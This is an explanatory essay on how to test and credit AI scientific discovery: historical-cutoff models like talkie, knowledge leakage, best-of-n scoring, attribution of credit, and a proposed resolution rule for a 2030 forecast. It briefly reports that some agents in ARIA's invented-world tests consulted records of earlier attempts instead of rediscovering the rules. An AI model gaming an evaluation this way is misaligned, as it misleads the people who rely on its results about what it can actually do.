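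Researchers have begun to build such models. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily about a report in Nature, reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift, who cannot tell gravity from acceleration. The model mostly failed, producing plausible period language with little grasp of the physics.

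Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. When given a few examples of Python, a programming language invented decades later, models of this kind could write some very short programs. In the best example, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Writing the decoder took real generalisation, though far less than Einstein's work did.

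The failures so far are poor evidence about what the best current systems can do. Too little of the writing of 1911 survives to train a 2026-class system on it alone. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Much of that text also comes from bad scans. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books were only 30% as efficient as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

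### How later knowledge leaks in

A rediscovery test fails if the system has already been exposed to the answer. This is called leakage, and it is very hard to prevent. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction and footnotes to an old one. Transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but an early version of talkie still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger version had information about the United Nations. They also used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, which is another way modern information can influence its answers.

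Researchers can measure some of this leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two tests based on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The first measures surprise, meaning how improbable a description of each event is according to the model, which should increase for events after the cutoff. The second uses direct questions about the events, and a correct answer about something after 1913 reveals a leak. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, reports that surprise also rose for models whose training text did not stop at 1840, so a rise does not prove that the cutoff worked.

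Neither check can rule out the most important leak, which is later text about the discovery itself. For example, a model's training data could contain nothing about the Second World War but still include one misdated footnote about curved spacetime.

It would be much more convenient to test a modern model and stop it from using what it has already learned. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt stating that the model's memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year, but the later knowledge remains in the model and can influence its answers. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from the model, along with everything from which the model could easily reconstruct it, then asking the model to derive the result from basic tools. A proof checker or a hidden set of tests would judge the answer. Success would be good evidence of real reasoning, but only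 if the removal was complete, which researchers cannot yet reliably guarantee.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead disguise the problem by turning landmark ideas into puzzles without their usual terms. The relativity formula that was still recognisable after renaming shows the limit of this approach. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, invented worlds with their own laws, so remembering real science cannot help. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* explains how an AI system uses simulated instruments to work out each world's rules. According to ARIA (2026), some agents still looked through the records of earlier attempts when they could, rather than rediscover the rules.

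Researchers can also use real papers published after a model's training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) used a pool of 30 papers from before and after this cutoff and found that agents did worse on the newer ones. This suggests that memory helped them with the older papers, but the sample is small and the newer papers may have been harder.

### What a pass would prove

If a clean model derived general relativity, it would show a rare ability, which would be evidence for forecasts that compare AI with Nobel winners. It would not have made a Nobel-level discovery in 2026, because physicists have had the theory since 1915 and would learn nothing new about gravity. To support a forecast of ability across most disciplines, AI would also have to pass such tests in several fields.

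The testers also help the system, even if nothing leaks. They know that the problem has a solution, that gravity is the right place to look and that the knowledge of 1911 is enough. Someone working on an unsolved problem knows none of this. Testers can also recognise the right answer. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing the key idea in one run, there is a 95% chance that the idea appears at least once in 300 runs (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The person who picks out that run has done the recognising that Hell considers part of the discovery.

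Scoring rules can have the same effect on a smaller scale. ARIA ran each model three times in every world of one benchmark and reported the best run. A model that succeeds in 30% of single runs would succeed in 66% of worlds on that measure. For another benchmark, ARIA gave each model 50 attempts and looked at the average and the spread, which better show how often a real laboratory could rely on the system.

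A good test would score the explanation separately from the predictions. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something useful, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system. Mullainathan would also judge theories by how simple they are and how much they explain.

A system that fails a rediscovery test may still make other discoveries. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Science and Technology Daily reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the system introduced small new abstractions and did not rely on brute force. The system also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, so the result does not refute Zahavy. But few prize-winning discoveries have needed a leap as large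 as Einstein's, and Nobel-level work by AI may not need one either.

### How much of the work the AI did

A panel could rate a finding above every past prize-winning discovery without knowing who was responsible for it, so a forecast about a discovery *by AI* needs a second test to establish whether AI made it.

Counting hours or computer time is misleading. About 950 agents found the enzyme system ART after a 21-hour search, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours. No human contribution could match that total, but the total doesn't show who had the important idea.

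Another approach is to ask what would have happened without each contributor. Suppose a team of chemists with an AI system had a 60% chance of making a discovery within five years, while the chemists alone had a 5% chance and the system alone 10%. Removing the system lowers the chance by 55 of the 60 points, so the system seems responsible for 92% of the success. Removing the chemists lowers it by 50 points, or 83%. The two shares add up to 175% because each side needed the other. This method can show that a contributor was indispensable, but it cannot divide the credit, and in practice somebody has to guess the probabilities.

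Listing the steps in a discovery and finding out whether a person or the AI system took each one is more practical. Yolanda Gil's description of an AI scientist includes three steps: choosing the question, the experiments and the data to analyse. The list should also include having the central idea and, from Hell, recognising its importance. Laboratory work matters less, since human scientists also win prizes for experiments that technicians carried out. The Nobel Turing Challenge's phrase "fully or highly autonomously" could then mean, for example, that the system took at least four of the five steps.

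Complete logs of the work would usually show who did what, but not whether a human hint made a difference. To test this, an independent group could rerun the same version of the system from the original prompt, without the hint. If the system reached the same idea in seven runs out of ten, the hint probably mattered little. The group would have to cut the system off from the internet and the old logs, or the system might look up its own discovery. The group could supply the recorded results of the original experiments to avoid repeating months of laboratory work.

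### A model resolution rule

The following rule is for the forecast that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system makes a Nobel-level discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine, and someone publishes it by 31 December 2030. |
| Panel | The organisers draw fifteen specialists by lot from the members of several national science academies. Nobody on the panel has a stake in the system, a competing system or the forecast. |
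| Comparison set | Twenty works that won the prize in the same field from 2001 to 2025. A separate group has already compared them in pairs and given each a strength. |
| Threshold | Panellists compare the discovery with all twenty and choose which has done more for science or for people. Its strength must at least equal that of the fifth-weakest work. A second panel, drawn in the same way, must reach the same result. |
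| AI's share | Complete logs show that the system had the central idea and did at least two of these: choosing the question, designing the experiments, interpreting the results. Ten of the fifteen members of the first panel must agree. |
| Replication | Two laboratories with no ties to the discoverers have reproduced the main result. |
| Review date | The panels decide by 31 December 2035, and their decision is final. If no discovery has passed, the forecast is false. |

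Each panel makes 300 comparisons, three times as many as in the worked example. Omar Yaghi's remarks about scarcity suggest that the standard could rise if AI makes great discoveries common, but the fixed comparison set prevents this. A Nobel Prize awarded before the review date could replace the two panels' votes on importance, but it would not determine the AI's share.

Replication may be the slowest part. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest policy question is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Laboratories that receive hundreds of these ideas may not test the important one by 2035.

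In an invented case, two chemists in 2029 ask an AI system for a way to make ammonia, the raw material of most fertiliser, without the great heat and pressure that factories now need. The system proposes an iron catalyst of a kind nobody has described and designs 60 experiments, which technicians carry out. The catalyst works at room temperature but fails after an hour. The system works out why and suggests a coating that makes the catalyst last for months. The chemists publish in May 2030, and laboratories in Japan and Germany reproduce the result by 2032. In 2035 the process has reached one pilot plant but no factory.

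The fifth-weakest work in the comparison set has a strength of 0.5. The first panel rates the catalyst 0.7 and the second rates it 0.6. Twelve panellists agree that the system had the central idea, designed the experiments and interpreted the results, although people chose the question. The forecast is true, and a forecaster who gave it an 80% probability gets a Brier score of 0.04.

Now suppose the logs show that one of the chemists typed "try a coating". Some panellists would think the coating was the central idea, because the catalyst was useless without it. If only nine of the fifteen still credited the system, the forecast would be false and the same person would score 0.64. If the company had kept the 2029 version of the system, running it again without the hint would help show whether it could think of the coating itself.

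The company also keeps the logs, and it could leave out the failed attempts in which people steered the system. The rule would be safer if the organisers required laboratories to deposit their logs with an outsider during the work. But a laboratory that didn't care about the forecast would have no reason to agree, and its discovery could then fail to qualify for lack of evidence.

Five years is too short to judge some discoveries. A panel meeting five years after Peyton Rous's work on chicken tumours would almost certainly have rejected it. If the review date were 2031, judges would see no pilot plant and might put the ammonia catalyst at 0.4, below the threshold. A later date would let judges recognise more discoveries whose importance takes time to show, but forecasters would wait longer for a score.

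Publicity could push the panels the other way. Panelists would probably know which discovery came from an AI system, and some would be impressed by that while others would resent it. Testing more candidates also raises the chance of a false pass. If 20 discoveries fall short of the standard but each has a 10% chance of getting past one panel by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Requiring discoveries to pass a second, independent panel as well would lower that to 18%, but a deserving discovery with a 70% chance at each panel would pass both only 49% of the time. Two panels that had read the same excited news coverage would not be independent, so the second would offer less protection than these figures suggest.

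The rule also excludes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there are no Nobel-winning works in mathematics to compare it with. A forecaster who wants to include mathematics could add a panel of mathematicians to compare proofs with results that won the Abel Prize, a Norwegian award often likened to the Nobel.
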